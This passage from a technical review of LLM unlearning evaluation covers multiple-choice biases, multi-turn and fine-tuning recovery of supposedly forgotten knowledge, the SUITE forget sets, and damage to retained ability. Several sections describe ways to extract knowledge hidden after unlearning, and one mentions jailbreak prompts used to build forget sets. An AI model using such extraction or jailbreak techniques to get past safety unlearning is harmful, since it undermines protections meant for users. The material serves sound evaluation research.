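| SimNPO | 57.2% | 57.2% | 49.5 |
| NPO | 71.0% | 71.1% | 44.8 |

NPO and SimNPO chose the last option regardless of its content. When Gu and colleagues moved the fifth option to random positions in a separate run, NPO chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7%, both close to the 20% expected by chance. RMU's figures were 18.3% and 15.5%. Only the original model chose the two at clearly different rates, 9.9% and 3.7%.

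Layout seems to strongly affect SimNPO's answers. A model that always chose the last option in four of the seven layouts and never in the other three would have an average of 57.1% and a spread of 49.5 points, almost exactly matching SimNPO's results. The switch from capital letters to other labels would explain that split, although this is an inference from the averages. The original model's spread was 23.7 points, so a change of layout can also shift answers without unlearning.

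Adding an "I don't know" option doesn't stop models from guessing. Before unlearning, Zephyr got about 35% of the biology questions wrong but chose "I don't know" on only 3.3%, so rarely choosing it is poor evidence that a model knows the answers. A high rate may only reflect a preference for the last position.

Some unlearned models don't choose any of the options. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives models the choices "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and labels replies that match none of them "Other". These replies were most common after unlearning on question-answer pairs, which sometimes left the model less able to follow instructions. Counting such replies as wrong answers would make general damage to the model look like forgetting.

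### Earlier turns in the conversation

Most tests ask each question in a fresh conversation, but users usually ask several in a row. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, put five questions before each multiple-choice item. These were either multiple-choice or open-ended, and came from the forgotten subject or from sociology. After each reply, a simulated user said whether it was right and, if not, gave the correct answer.

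The table shows accuracy on the final biology item, scored by letter. The retain term for NPO keeps the model's predictions on other text close to the original model's.

| Model | No earlier turns | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, open | Sociology, multiple choice | Sociology, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 67.3% | 73.9% | 73.1% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3, GradDiff | 26.5% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 30.3% |
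| Llama 3, NPO with retain term | 25.8% | 33.0% | 32.4% | 33.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 27.2% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr, original | 62.5% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| Zephyr, GradDiff | 25.5% | 32.9% | 28.6% | 31.0% | 26.6% |
| Zephyr, NPO with retain term | 25.0% | 35.0% | 24.8% | 26.1% | 24.7% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0% | 25.3% | 26.5% | 29.9% | 30.0% |

Llama 3 models unlearned with GradDiff or NPO recovered a little knowledge whatever the earlier turns contained. On Zephyr, most of the recovery required earlier turns in multiple-choice format, and it was stronger when those turns covered the forgotten subject. The gains were small after correction for guessing. For Llama 3 with NPO, the estimated share of known answers rose from 1% to 11% after multiple-choice turns on sociology, compared with 59% for the original model in the same setting.

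Some of the gain came from the model recovering its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions. NPO had cut Llama 3's accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 57.4% to 28.4%, which is close to chance. After the sociology multiple-choice turns, MMLU accuracy rose to 36.9%. The biology score rose by about the same amount, so the low biology score without earlier turns reflected both general damage and forgetting.

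After unlearning with RMU, Llama 3 kept most of its general ability, scoring 55.2% on MMLU, but its score fell to 23.0% when the five biology turns came first. Once the conversation included unlearned material, the model could no longer answer questions on other subjects. A developer who tests each question alone would miss this problem, which would affect anyone who asks about an unlearned subject and then changes topic.

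Pan and Wang also replaced the live exchange with five solved examples. After NPO with ordinary retain-set training, Zephyr's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 37.9% when the examples were multiple-choice questions from the forgotten subject, the largest rise on the biology questions. The same examples in open-ended form had no effect. When a model scores near chance, rerunning the test after a few solved items in the same format is an easy extra check.

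### When a score at chance hides knowledge

A chance score shows only that the model's chosen letters are no more accurate than guesses. Six of Pan and Wang's 14 unlearned models have exactly the same biology accuracy, 24.67%, in at least one setting. They most likely gave the same letter to every question, since the share of questions with that letter as the right answer never changes. A model that always picks one letter can still rank the other letters correctly.

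Pan and Wang tested for hidden knowledge by telling the model that its answer was wrong and removing that option from the choices. On questions a model had first got wrong, guessing would then succeed a third of the time. The GA version of Llama 3 scored 25.0% at first, then chose correctly on 67.5% of the questions it had missed. After correction for guessing, this corresponds to knowing about 51% of the answers, close to the original model's 56% on its first attempt. GA had therefore removed very little, although its first answers alone would have suggested almost complete forgetting. NPO with the retain term reached 59.9% and RMU only 36.8%, so RMU had either hidden much less knowledge or removed more.

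Fine-tuning can recover knowledge even when a model scores near chance on multiple-choice questions. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which unlearning with RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning the unlearned model on five retain-set examples raised its score to 62.4%. Five examples from outside the forget set could not have taught it the answers to more than a thousand questions.

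A model that scores at chance on multiple-choice questions may still answer open questions correctly. In the comparison by Fan, Wang and colleagues, two versions of Llama 3 scored nearly the same on multiple-choice biology questions, 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU. The researchers then had both models write replies and used an entailment model to check whether each reply implied the right answer. This was true of 2% of replies after NPO and 16% after RMU, compared with 70% for the original model. Two other judges gave similar results.

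NPO's low score may overstate how much knowledge it removed, because the score came largely from malformed text and the model's general abilities had also suffered. The 16% may include guesses. In the example that Fan and colleagues print, the prompt for a written reply still lists the four options, so a model could copy the right one by luck. A cleaner test would leave the options out, as an ordinary user's question would.

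Unlearning on multiple-choice items makes this mistake more likely. Training can directly lower the probability of the correct letter while barely changing the written answer, so the model would score at chance on the test but still answer correctly in ordinary use.

### A protocol

1. Write four options of the same type and similar length, such as four plausible years, and avoid "all of the above". Run the items on a retain-only reference model, and rewrite those it gets right in every order. If no reference model exists, give the items to a model that is unlikely to know the facts.
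2. Ask each item four times, with the right answer in each position. Report the average accuracy and the share of items that the model gets right in all four. Only the second figure should enter a worst-case score.
3. Record the probability of each letter, the most likely token overall, and the probability of each answer text. Check how often the model picks each letter, and look at its second choice if it nearly always picks the same one.
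4. Repeat the test with different option labels, and again after five solved multiple-choice items on an unrelated subject.
5. Ask an open version of every item with no options in the prompt, and give the retain set the same tests.

Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage for every format side by side. For a single fact, the paired versions can give four results:

| Open question | Multiple choice, all four positions | Likely explanation | What to check |
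|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The fact is still there | Whether the reference model also gets it right |
| Wrong | Right | The model recognises the answer but doesn't produce it | Whether the options give it away |
| Right | Wrong | The model can no longer choose options reliably | Multiple-choice accuracy on the retain set |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model has forgotten the fact or has become worse in general | Both formats on the retain set |

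## Widening the forget set to more question forms

If unlearning works only on question forms close to those used in training, the obvious remedy is to train on more forms. A forget set's coverage is the range of question forms it contains for each fact. Experiments on coverage are easy to misread because a wider forget set usually comes with other changes, such as a longer training run or a better retain set, that can reduce leakage on their own.

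### The SUITE dataset

The most detailed experiment is by Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. They built SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), which covers four topics that language models learned about in their original training: the 1986 Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Gemini 3 Pro listed 25 facts per topic, and the researchers checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Each fact has a question in three forms.

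| Form | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | Training and testing |
| Reversed | Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff? | Training and testing |
| Indirect | How many seconds into its flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur? | Testing only |

Each question has 15 variants, ten reworded and five fill-in-the-blank. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test variants, so the two sets are less likely to share phrasing. A language model judges the answers, and scoring follows the worst-case rule. Each topic has only 25 facts, so a single fact changes the score by 4 percentage points, and small differences between methods on one topic mean very little.

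The researchers' instructions to Gemini help it write fair reversed questions. "Seven crew members" also describes the Columbia, so a question about the Challenger needs a further detail, such as its 73-second flight. The instructions also ban questions with only two possible answers, such as left or right, because a model could guess correctly, and they require each question to specify the unit of the answer.

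A reversed question in SUITE asks which topic a fact belongs to, so all 25 questions about the Challenger have much the same answer. A model can get them right by recognising that the question is about a shuttle disaster, even if it has lost the specific detail. Only two shuttles were ever lost in flight, which makes the answer easier to guess. High leakage on these questions shows that the model still connects the description with the Challenger, but is weaker evidence that it kept 25 separate facts.

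The retain set is unusually varied too. It has 16 levels of related material, from the shuttle's earlier flights to distant subjects such as the International Space Station. Other questions have the same form as a forget question but a different subject, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Some use a word from the forget set in another sense, as in the ocean trench called Challenger Deep. The rest are general knowledge. The test uses different retain questions from training, and only the test includes the five most distant levels.

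### Direct questions alone and the full set

To measure what the extra material contributes, Peleg and colleagues also made a narrow version of the Challenger data, modelled on LPF. Its forget set has 400 rows, all direct questions and their variants, and its retain set has 125 questions on five nearby subjects, including the Columbia disaster and Apollo 13. The full forget set is almost the same size, with 375 direct rows and 75 reversed ones, so each fact appears in direct form slightly less often than in the narrow version.

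They used each set to make Llama 3.2 3B unlearn the topic, then tested every model on the full range of questions. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the narrow set and the one after it is for the full set. The leakage columns apply the worst-case rule to each kind of question. JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains the model to refuse.

| Method | Leakage, reversed questions | Leakage, direct or indirect questions | Accuracy on the retain set |
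|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 92% | 51.1% |
| GradDiff | 8% → 0% | 12% → 4% | 23.8% → 45.2% |
| JensUn | 12% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 45.7% → 49.1% |
| NPO | 92% → 0% | 28% → 12% | 40.8% → 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% → 24% | 24% → 20% | 39.5% → 46.8% |
| RMU | 100% → 96% | 80% → 68% | 46.9% → 49.8% |
| JensUn++ | 4% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 47.1% → 50.5% |

The largest changes are in reversed questions. After narrow training, the NPO and PDU models could still name the shuttle for 23 of the 25 facts. When the forget set included reversed questions, the NPO model could name it for none and the PDU model for six. As in the Stephen King example, training on one direction had little effect on the other. The narrow set never penalised "Challenger" as an answer, and adding 75 rows that did was enough to stop the NPO model from naming the shuttle. But the reversed questions share an answer, so the model may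 have learned to withhold one name and lost little else.

GradDiff, JensUn and JensUn++ leaked little on reversed questions even after narrow training, but they also forgot related facts they should have kept. All three got every test question about the shuttle's other flights and history wrong, while the original model got 44% right. GradDiff's accuracy on the whole retain set also fell by more than half. After training on the full set, JensUn++ answered 36% of the questions about the shuttle itself correctly and still leaked none of the forget facts.

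Wider coverage did almost nothing for RMU, whose worst-case score over all forms stayed at 100%. Peleg and colleagues found a likely cause when they asked the narrowly trained model ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger". It produced gibberish for all ten, but gave readable, though often wrong, answers when the word was in lower case. RMU seems to have tied its disturbance to the capitalised name, so reversed and indirect questions, which don't contain the name, don't set it off. Stronger training with the full set didn't solve this either. At the highest learning rate tried, the model still answered 76% of the reversed questions, while its MMLU score had fallen from 58.0% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing.

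### How much of the gain comes from coverage

The full set differs from the narrow one in several ways, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the reversed questions. The researchers also tuned the learning rate separately for each set, but this doesn't explain the drop in leakage. Their published searches include runs with matching or nearly matching settings, and the drop appears there too. With the same learning rate and loss weights, PDU leaked 92% of the facts through reversed questions after narrow training and 8% after full training. NPO went from 92% to 4% with almost identical settings.

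Part of the full-set models' advantage could come from longer training, if they had twice as many passes through the data as the narrow models. Peleg and colleagues report ten passes for the narrow runs and 20 for their standard runs, with an exception for "Challenger baseline runs" that could be read in more than one way.

How the researchers combined the forget and retain sets also matters. In the full set, they matched every forget row with a retain row in the same format. For example, a forget question about the seconds between liftoff and break-up goes with the question about Usain Bolt's time. This should teach the model to respond to a question's subject rather than its format. The narrow data had no questions of this kind, and after training on it, GradDiff's accuracy on test questions with familiar formats but unrelated subjects fell from 36% to 6%.

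Peleg and colleagues then trained on the full set without the matching, which roughly separates the effect of the matching from the effect of the data. The table shows worst-case leakage across direct, reversed and indirect questions.

| Method | Narrow set | Full set, unmatched | Full set, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| JensUn | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| NPO | 96% | 28% | 12% |
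| PDU | 92% | 72% | 36% |

Training on the full set cut NPO's leakage by 68 points without matching, and matching cut it by another 16. PDU gained more from matching than from the full set. GradDiff leaked more after unmatched training on the full set than after narrow training, probably because the narrow run used a learning rate ten times as high and badly damaged the model. Matching didn't clearly improve accuracy on the retain set, which rose for JensUn and JensUn++ but fell slightly for the other three methods tested.

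The published ablation, which removes one part of the training data at a time, can't show which part reduced leakage. It removes only parts of the retain set, namely the questions with a familiar shape, the general knowledge or the questions that reuse words from the forget set. It also covers only JensUn++, which had leaked just one fact even after narrow training, so there was little leakage to explain. Leakage stayed at zero in every version. Only retain-set accuracy visibly changed, falling from 50.5% to 48.5% without the familiar shapes and by a percentage point or less without either of the other parts.

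A cleaner test would give both models the full retain set, the same matching and the same number of training steps. One forget set would include the 75 reversed rows, and the other would replace them with 75 more wordings of the direct questions. Any difference in leakage on reversed questions would then come from whether the forget set included that form. The same design works for any other question form a developer might add.

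### The result on other topics

Peleg and colleagues also used the Challenger topic for tuning, so it probably shows the methods at their best. In another experiment, they unlearned all four topics at once with the full set, using the settings from the Challenger runs. The table shows leakage on reversed questions, which were part of the training for every topic.

| Method | Challenger | Salem | Steve Jobs | Britney Spears |
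|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 96% | 76% | 92% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NPO | 12% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| PDU | 28% | 92% | 32% | 32% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

Measured with reversed questions, GradDiff, NPO and PDU removed almost none of the models' knowledge of Salem, even though the models had trained on such questions. When the researchers unlearned the topics one after another, models unlearned with these methods still leaked between 60% and 80% on Salem.

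The retain set may be responsible. For Salem, it includes questions about other places called Salem and about a 1914 fire in the Massachusetts town. GradDiff, NPO and PDU all train the model to give the correct retain answers, and some of those answers may contain the name that the reversed questions ask for. JensUn and JensUn++ only hold the model to its original behaviour on the retain set, which would raise the name's probability less. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, anyone adding reversed questions should check how often the answers to those questions are also answers in the retain set.

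### Questions that no model trained on

The indirect questions show how far forgetting spreads to a form that training left out. The reversed questions in the test don't show this, because they reword questions from the training data. On the Challenger topic, after narrow training, the indirect questions exposed three more facts than direct questions alone for each of GradDiff, NPO and PDU, and 19 more for RMU. After full training, the extra leaks fell to none for GradDiff, one fact for NPO, two for PDU and 15 for RMU. Apart from RMU's, these numbers are small, but all four fell.

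The results over all four topics are more reliable because each fact then counts for only one point. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B after it unlearned the topics one after another with the full set. The last column adds disguised versions of the direct questions, which were also new to the models.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Direct, indirect or reversed | With disguised questions added |
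|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71% | 74% | 95% | 96% |
| GradDiff | 6% | 13% | 38% | 40% |
| JensUn | 0% | 8% | 14% | 16% |
| NPO | 5% | 12% | 29% | 29% |
| PDU | 0% | 20% | 33% | 35% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

PDU's model answered no direct question correctly in any wording, but it revealed a fifth of the facts when the questions didn't name the subject. Adding these indirect questions raised the original model's score by only 3 points, so the added questions themselves explain very little of PDU's 20-point rise. JensUn's 8 points are the same kind of leakage. A forget set with two question forms and 15 variants of each question therefore still allowed leakage on indirect questions, a form it didn't include, and for most methods this leakage was larger than the leakage on direct questions.

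The effect is smaller in Qwen3.5 9B, where indirect questions added 2 points for PDU and 4 for NPO. But those models had lost much more general knowledge, with retain-set accuracy down from 52% to about 30%, so their low leakage isn't good evidence of precise forgetting.

The ten types of disguised question include French and Spanish translations, scrambled word order, random capitals, letters swapped for digits, role-play and riddles. These questions raised worst-case leakage by at most 2 points when the models unlearned the topics in sequence and by at most 5 when they unlearned them together. Peleg and colleagues take this as evidence that the forgetting carries over to types of question the models had never seen.

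That conclusion seems a little too strong, because all ten types are versions of the direct questions, which the forget set covered thoroughly. The ten types were also fairly weak probes, since the original model revealed 64% of the facts in response to them, compared with 71% for ordinary direct questions. French and Spanish are also easier cases than a language in another script, as Lizzo and Heck's tests showed.

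### More wordings of the same form

Adding more wordings of a question form already in the forget set is easier than adding a new form, such as reversed questions. Singh and colleagues tested extra wordings on LPF by training some models with five rewordings of each question and others with none. The models without rewordings were trained for 60 passes through the data and the others for ten, so each fact came up equally often.

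| Method | Worst-case leakage, no rewordings | Worst-case leakage, five rewordings | Retain-set accuracy, no rewordings | Retain-set accuracy, five rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 76% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 2% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| NPO | 3% | 6% | 14.1% | 44.8% |
| SimNPO | 29% | 32% | 45.4% | 50.4% |
| RMU | 19% | 12% | 59.4% | 59.1% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 50.4% | 56.0% |

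Training with rewordings didn't reduce leakage for GradDiff, NPO or SimNPO. Their leakage scores were 2 or 3 points higher, which is within the range of chance for 100 facts. Only RMU seems to benefit, but its figures are suspect because its worst-case leakage, MMLU score, repetitiveness and response quality all match those of a run without rewordings at a higher learning rate. The 7-point improvement may come from the learning rate instead.

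The number of training steps appears to matter more here than the number of wordings. Ten passes over six wordings closed the gap left by the earlier five-pass runs about as well as 60 passes over one wording did. Adding rewordings without cutting the number of passes also adds training steps, so a comparison that does this would wrongly attribute the effect of the extra training to the rewordings.

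Rewordings may still be worth using because they may help the model keep the knowledge in the retain set. NPO kept 44.8% accuracy on retained questions with them and only 14.1% without. The researchers also reworded the retain questions, so some or all of this benefit may come from that. Sixty passes over one fixed wording of each retain question could easily teach the model those sentences without protecting the knowledge behind them.

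Longer training doesn't always make up for a forget set that covers too few question forms. On RWKU, Singh and colleagues left out rewordings because the paragraphs in its forget data are already repetitive. When they raised the number of passes from five to ten, GradDiff's worst-case leakage on open questions fell from 22.1% to 9.2% and DPO's from 42.0% to 30.5%. NPO's stayed at about half (50.4% and 52.7%), so for NPO, changing the kind of example is more promising than adding passes.

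### Statements for completion tests

After unlearning training on questions, a model can still finish a sentence that contains the fact. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, tested whether training on statements fixes this. They first instructed the model to act as if it had never known the Harry Potter novels. They recorded its scores for the most likely first words of its reply, then trained a copy to produce the same scores without the instruction. The forget set was only 100 questions, with no answers.

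For the completion test, they rewrote the questions as passages for the model to continue. They also turned the questions into statements to make a second training set. The table shows the word overlap between the model's continuation and the true one for 100 Potter passages and 100 general-knowledge passages.

| Training data | Overlap on Potter passages | Overlap on general passages |
|---|---|---|
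| None (original model) | 26.5% | 65.8% |
| Questions | 7.1% | 55.3% |
| Statements | 1.6% | 67.2% |

The model trained on questions kept 27% of its original overlap on the Potter passages, compared with 13% on ordinary Potter questions, so some forgetting was lost when the format changed. Training on statements reduced the 27% to 6% and returned the score on general passages to its original level. There is no retain-only reference model, so part of the remaining overlap may be common words that any model would produce.

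However, Zhong and colleagues changed both the format of the forget set and the instruction. The instruction for the statement version asked the model to continue the text naturally and avoid references to the novels, which suits a completion test better than an instruction written for questions. The gain could come from the instruction, the format or both. They also give no results for the statement-trained model on ordinary questions. It may have become worse on those, in which case the leak has only moved from one format to the other. A natural next experiment is to mix questions and statements in one forget set, with a separate instruction for each.

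Their results for other methods show that matching the training format more closely to the test format isn't always enough. They trained GA, with a term that holds the model's predictions on retained questions steady, once on the text of the books and once on question-answer pairs. The overlap on Potter questions was 27.2% with the text and 27.4% with the pairs, against 32.1% for the original model, so training on the tested format made almost no difference. For NPO with the same term, question-answer pairs did lower the overlap further, from 28.9% to 21.6%. But that run used five passes instead of one, and the overlap on retained questions fell from 80.3% to 26.4%.

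### Variety in machine-written forget sets

Developers often have to remove a whole subject, and then they can't list every fact in advance. Language models can write the forget set for them. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, gave GPT-4o-mini only the name of a subject, such as biosecurity, and built the set in three steps:

1. The model divides the subject into ten subfields.
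2. For each subfield it writes 20 points for each of four audiences, from primary-school pupils to doctoral students, which makes 800 points.
3. It writes five textbook-style chapters on each point. The researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and keep the 20,000 longest.

They compared the textbook set with a simple list of key facts about the subject, written by GPT-4o-mini, and with the forget set experts assembled for WMDP. They tested two models and three unlearning methods on biology and cybersecurity. The score was half the percentage fall in accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, minus half the average percentage fall on three tests of general ability. The textbook set beat the simple list in ten of the 12 comparisons and beat the experts' set in three.

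Whether unlearning works can depend on the choice of forget set. On Llama 3 with RMU, the original model answered 71.0% of the biology questions correctly. Accuracy was 71.2% after unlearning with the simple list, 49.2% with the textbook set and 27.8% with the experts' set. A poor set can also damage the model's other abilities. When the researchers unlearned cybersecurity from Mistral 7B with a set that other researchers had collected from websites, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 50.2% to 4.5%. The WMDP experts' set left that score at 48.2%.

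For Harry Potter, the textbook set gave better results than either excerpts from the novels or chapters that GPT-4o-mini wrote without the earlier steps. A novel spreads its facts through dialogue and description, whereas a textbook states them plainly, which is closer to what the test's trivia questions require. The protected text may therefore be a poor forget set for removing the knowledge in it after a copyright request.

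Zhu and colleagues credit the variety of the text, which they measure by how much the passages in a set repeat one another's wording. They found that the full procedure produced more varied text and that unlearning worked better overall with more varied sets. Most of this variety, however, comes from covering more subfields and levels of detail, which largely means including more facts. The forget sets contain only statements, and the test of forgetting is always multiple choice. The experiment therefore supports covering a subject thoroughly, but gives little evidence on whether a given fact needs several question forms.

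Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, treat the two cases separately. For a whole subject, their system, BiForget, has the model that is about to be unlearned write its own forget set. BiForget first turns a list of characters or concepts into questions and summaries. It then uses jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safeguards, and keeps question-answer pairs to which the model gives unusually high probability. The resulting set contains several forms and, like Shah and colleagues' test questions, has the advantage of being drawn from what the model itself can say. For Harry Potter, the researchers report that the set was half the size of the textbook one but more varied, and that it made forgetting more robust.

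For single facts, BiForget only asks the model to reword each statement. Xu and colleagues used sentence embeddings to track how much new meaning each round of rewordings added. On TOFU, this levelled off after about one round, so they conclude that one round is usually enough, which saves computing time.

A measure of meaning is a poor guide to coverage, though. A good rewording keeps the meaning the same, so the measure should level off quickly even if the model could still answer every new wording. Reversed questions and multiple-choice items would also add little by this measure, although results on SUITE and ORT show that they can cause much more leakage than rewordings do. A developer deciding when to stop adding examples can instead count the question forms the forget set includes for each fact, and test the model after each addition on a form that is still held out.

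## Weighing less leakage against lost ability, and deciding when to stop

Adding question forms to a forget set can reduce leakage, but it can also damage more of what the model should keep. Whether another form is worth adding depends on both effects. The damage is harder to measure because it can affect almost anything the model knows.

### Testing what the model should keep

SUITE, the dataset by Peleg and colleagues, tests retained knowledge with several kinds of question. The table gives Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on each kind after it unlearned the Challenger disaster using the narrow forget set, which contained only direct questions.

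| Kind of question | Original | GradDiff | NPO | PDU | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the shuttle itself | 44.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Nearby subjects, such as the Columbia disaster | 36.0% | 13.6% | 20.8% | 24.0% | 37.6% |
| More distant subjects, such as the International Space Station | 47.6% | 18.8% | 38.0% | 34.0% | 44.8% |
| Same shape as a forget question, different subject | 36.0% | 6.0% | 26.0% | 20.0% | 34.0% |
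| Shares a word with the forget topic | 70.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| General knowledge | 86.0% | 64.0% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

NPO, PDU and RMU would all have passed a test of general knowledge alone, because their scores stayed within 2 points of the original model's. But NPO lost more than 40% of its accuracy on nearby subjects, and the RMU model could not answer any question about the shuttle's other flights and history. RMU did little harm to the nearby subjects, so a test that left out the shuttle itself would have missed most of the damage.

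Questions with a familiar shape catch models that have learned to react to how a question begins, whatever its topic, while questions with shared words catch models that have learned to react to those words. One shared-word question asks which letter is the first to appear a second time in "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but after narrow training with each of six methods, only the JensUn++ model still did.

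Retain questions that the model saw in training are poor evidence of how much ability it has kept. After narrow training, the NPO model answered 76.5% of them correctly, compared with 27.7% for the original model. On new questions about the same subjects, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 20.8%. Testing only on the training questions would have made it look as if unlearning had improved the model.

Unlearning can damage some abilities that fixed tests don't cover. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) took keywords from harmful text the models were meant to forget and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If the text explained how to mix chemicals for a bomb, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. They tested models unlearned with four methods, including RMU and versions of GA and NPO with a retain term. A judge model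 gave 75.2% of the replies to these questions the lowest possible mark, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish, although the original model could answer the questions.

They then trained another model to search for harmless questions, on any subject, that the unlearned models would answer badly. The failure rate on these questions was 98.7%, which isn't an ordinary error rate because the researchers kept only those that had already drawn the worst replies. The search is still a good way to find damage that nobody thought to test for.

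Repairing this damage is harder than finding it. Ko and colleagues added the failed questions to the retain set, unlearned again and searched for failures again. New failures appeared as the old ones were fixed, and restoring the lost answers made it harder to keep the harmful content out. A developer who repeats this cycle needs to keep some retain questions out of training, or the score will only show that the last repairs worked.

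### Broken text and MMLU scores

MMLU is the most common check on general ability, but its questions are answered with a single letter. Peleg and colleagues also had each model reply to 500 everyday requests from AlpacaEval. They measured how varied the word pairs and triples in the replies were, so a model that repeats itself gets a low score. For 100 of the requests, a judge model compared the reply with the original model's. A quality score of 50 appears to mean a tie.

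The table shows what happened to PDU on the Challenger topic as the learning rate rose.

| Learning rate | Worst-case leakage | Retain accuracy | MMLU | Variety of wording | Reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 51.1% | 58.0% | 752 | – |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 49.8% | 58.3% | 734 | 49.0 |
| 0.000003 | 36% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 648 | 39.9 |
| 0.000005 | 20% | 43.5% | 57.9% | 362 | 21.5 |
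| 0.000008 | 16% | 40.6% | 56.1% | 292 | 17.7 |

At a learning rate of 0.000005, the MMLU score was almost the same as before unlearning, but the variety of wording had halved and the judge usually preferred the original model's replies. Someone who looked only at leakage and MMLU would pick this setting over 0.000003. SimNPO gave similar results. At one setting it scored 59.0% on MMLU, one point above the original model, with a reply quality of 33.2.

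Small errors add up over a long reply, which probably explains much of the difference. Suppose unlearning gives the model a 1% chance of making an error at each token. A one-letter answer then has no error 99% of the time, but a 200-token reply has no errors only $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, of the time. MMLU also requires the model only to recognise an answer, not to produce it.

Unlearning can break a model's replies to the forget questions without changing its MMLU score much. After Llama unlearned all four SUITE topics in sequence, 84% of its replies to forget questions were gibberish with GradDiff, 80% with PDU, 25% with NPO and none with JensUn++. All of these models scored within a point of the original on MMLU.

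Whether gibberish is an acceptable output depends on the purpose of unlearning. Yao and colleagues would accept it in place of harmful text. But a model that can't give the right answer may invent one. In one published example, a model unlearned with GradDiff answered a question about Britney Spears with invented allegations. For a privacy request, such an answer could be worse than the original leak.

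### The trade-off in one sweep

Changing the weight on the retain set is the most direct way to balance reduced leakage against lost ability. Peleg and colleagues varied this weight and the learning rate for GradDiff on the Challenger topic, using the full SUITE forget set.

| Learning rate | Retain weight | Worst-case leakage | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 100% | 51.1% |
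| 0.0000003 | 1 | 40% | 45.8% |
| 0.0000004 | 1 | 8% | 43.8% |
| 0.0000005 | 0.5 | 68% | 46.8% |
| 0.0000005 | 1 | 0% | 41.4% |
| 0.0000005 | 2 | 4% | 45.2% |
| 0.0000005 | 5 | 60% | 47.4% |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0% | 39.7% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2 let one more of the 25 facts leak and recovered 3.8 points of retain accuracy. Raising it from 2 to 5 let 14 more leak and recovered only another 2.2 points. The researchers chose 2, which is the best of these settings unless a single leak is unacceptable.

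The full sweep is less orderly than those three rows. The model trained with a weight of 0.5 leaked 68% of the facts, although that weight should protect the retain set least and forget most. Each setting has only one published result, so this could be an odd run, and the setting that looks best could also have been lucky. Two settings can also have similar retain accuracy but very different leakage. With a learning rate of 0.0000003 and a weight of 1, the model had 45.8% retain accuracy and leaked ten facts, while the chosen setting had 45.2% and leaked one. It is therefore worth varying both the learning rate and the weight before concluding that a method can't do better.

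A setting that works on one topic may also fail on the next, as GradDiff's did on the Salem witch trials.

### Adding languages one at a time

Skow and colleagues measured how much each addition to a forget set reduces leakage, although they added languages and kept the kind of question the same. They taught three small models TOFU's invented facts in three sets of six languages, which made nine models. Two of the sets were:

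- English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese
- English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili

The remaining set contained six languages that use Latin script.

For each of the nine models, they ran SimNPO on every choice of one, two or three of the six languages, which makes 6 + 15 + 20 = 41 runs per model. Every run followed their 95% stopping rule. They then measured residual access in each language left out, with both question and answer in that language. The table averages their results over the nine models.

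| Languages in the forget set | Residual access, best choice | Residual access, average choice | Residual access, worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

With an average choice, the second and third languages each closed a little over 20 points of the gap, so the benefit had not started to level off. The number of languages left out shrinks from five to three as the forget set grows. This doesn't distort the average column, because every language is left out equally often across all the choices. It does affect the best and worst columns, because a choice can look good by including the hardest-to-reach languages and leaving only easy ones for the test.

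These figures also come from a single training order, and the order affects the results considerably. For Qwen and the set with Hausa and Nepali, the best choice of three languages had a residual access of 0.08. When the researchers repeated the runs with five training orders, no choice of three averaged below 0.34 for that model. Across all nine models, the average residual access for three languages rose from 0.36 to 0.41.

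They also unlearned the facts in all six languages at once and had a judge model read the replies.

| Languages in the forget set | Replies that gave the full answer | Gibberish replies | Fall in probability of retained answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

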